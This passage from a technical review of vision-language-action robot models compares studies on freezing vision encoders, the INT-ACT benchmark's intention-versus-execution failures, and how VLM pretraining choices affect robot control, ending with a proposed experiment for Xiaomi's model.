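Zhang and colleagues found that a VLM's vision encoder needs to change for robot control. Freezing it reduced the average number of tasks completed on CALVIN from 3.86 to 2.86 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and from 3.51 to 0.50 for PaliGemma. Freezing the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text tokens, made almost no difference.

They conclude that vision matters more than language. The comparison is a little uneven, because word embeddings are only the input to the language layers, which could still change. The freezing tests by Huang and colleagues suggest the opposite, perhaps because one of their model's two vision encoders could still adapt.

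In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a VLM of the same size and family as Xiaomi's backbone, to predict robot movements as tokens. They then used it to build a robot model with a frozen vision encoder, which they tested on SimplerEnv. The robot model succeeded 27.6% of the time without the token training, 28.0% when only the language layers could change during that training, and 45.7% when the vision encoder could change.

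The first step used recordings of real scenes, so the encoder wasn't just adapting to simulated images. It probably had to learn details that matter for movement but that questions about images rarely require. A model can identify a brick as red and on the left without representing the exact angle of its edges, but a gripper has to line up with them.

This supports Xiaomi's decision to train the backbone on movements before freezing it. It also shows a limit of preserving the original VLM, since some of the changes that robot training makes are necessary if the original image features are inadequate for control. Training should then add what the robot needs without destroying the rest. Measuring how closely the model still resembles the original isn't enough to check this, because both necessary and destructive changes reduce the resemblance.

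### The right object, but the wrong movement

A robot can also choose the correct object and still fail to pick it up. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks, to distinguish this failure from choosing the wrong object. The researchers counted an intention as correct if the gripper came close to the right object at any point, and separately recorded whether the robot grasped it and completed the task. Each model attempted each task 72 times.

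The researchers tested two versions of π0, both trained on the Bridge-V2 recordings. One started from Physical Intelligence's model, which already had general robot training, and the other started directly from the VLM PaliGemma. They also tested SpatialVLA, as well as Magma, whose developers had mixed image-text data into its training. The table shows success rates before and after the researchers changed the instructions.

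| Change | π0, directly from PaliGemma | π0, with general robot training | SpatialVLA | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different words for the action | 68.1 → 58.0 | 47.6 → 38.5 | 39.6 → 29.2 | 29.2 → 27.1 |
| Object described by its appearance | 79.9 → 61.5 | 59.8 → 43.1 | 43.8 → 39.6 | 35.1 → 25.0 |
| Added negation | 63.2 → 39.2 | 46.5 → 22.2 | 22.9 → 22.9 | 27.7 → 14.2 |

Magma's success rate fell the least when the verbs in the instructions changed, and Fang and colleagues suggest that its image-text training may be the reason. But Magma had the lowest success rate to begin with, and it succeeded about half as often when the instructions included a negation, such as telling the robot not to take another object. These results don't show that image-text training made Magma robust to language changes in general.

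Understanding a new verb well enough to find the right object is evidently not enough for a robot to move reliably. When instructions used different action words, the π0 model trained directly from PaliGemma moved to the right object 99.3% of the time but completed the task in only 58.0% of attempts. Fang and colleagues then trained a π0 model on reworded instructions as well. It went to the right object equally often before and after the action words changed, but its success rate still fell from 56.6% to 45.1%.

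This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, whose robots usually went for the old object when the instruction named a new one. But most of the basic INT-ACT scenes contain only the object to move and its destination, so the robot has few chances to choose wrongly. When Fang and colleagues added distracting objects and made the instruction depend on everyday knowledge, the robots chose wrongly much more often. In one scene, the robot had to pick up orange juice near an orange, and all the models often tried to take the wrong object. Magma moved to the right object 55.6% of the time across such tasks, and the π0 model trained directly from PaliGemma did so 55.0% of the time, so image-text training gave Magma no clear advantage on them.

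The two π0 models provide a little evidence about forgetting. The one with more robot training did worse overall, and when action words changed, it went to the right object 88.9% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the other. Longer training on movements may have eroded more of the VLM's language ability. Another possible explanation is that it prepared the model for robots that move differently from the one in the test.

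### Do these findings conflict?

Most of the apparent conflict disappears because the experiments tested different things. Zhang and colleagues changed which VLM the robot model started from and found that a higher general score did not reliably predict better control. Lin and colleagues compared training schedules that started from the same VLM but differed in whether it went on training with image questions. Both results can be true, because a robot may need most of the knowledge in an ordinary VLM but gain little from the additional abilities of a better one. Sorting Lego, for example, depends heavily on recognising bricks but not on reading dense bar charts.

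Zhang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues got conflicting results from adding data that seems useful for robots. Both teams used RoboPoint, a set of questions that train a VLM to point to places in an image. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on it before the robot training. The VLM became about 20% better at pointing, but the robot model's score on CALVIN fell slightly, from 3.86 to 3.78 completed tasks. Six other kinds of training, including one that mixed robot questions with general ones, also lowered the score a little. Lin and colleagues combined RoboPoint with another set of spatial questions, and their robot improved even when they used the questions only before the robot training.

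The starting VLMs may explain this. Qwen2.5-VL had already been trained extensively to answer questions, so a narrower dataset had less to add and could displace something useful. The version of PaliGemma 2 that Toyota used could barely answer questions in the expected form, so it had much more to gain. The tests also differed, since CALVIN has no equivalent of Toyota's real instructions about unfamiliar objects. But the choice of tests can't explain everything, because CALVIN's new environment changes how the scene looks, and Toyota's robot improved under similar changes.

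If the starting VLM is the main reason, added knowledge should help Xiaomi's model less than Toyota found, because Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct was already good at answering questions about images. Preserving its knowledge could still matter, since the model has more to forget.

Xiaomi could test whether preserving these abilities helps by training three versions of its model. The first would train on robot data alone and the second on the full mixture. The third would use the same images and questions as the second, but with the original Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct's own answers as the labels, so that the image-text training would preserve existing abilities and teach almost nothing new. After adapting all three to the same robot, Xiaomi could test them on reworded instructions and unfamiliar objects. If the third did as well as the second, preservation would account for most of the benefit. If it did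 no better than the first, the benefit would come from the new things the mixture teaches.
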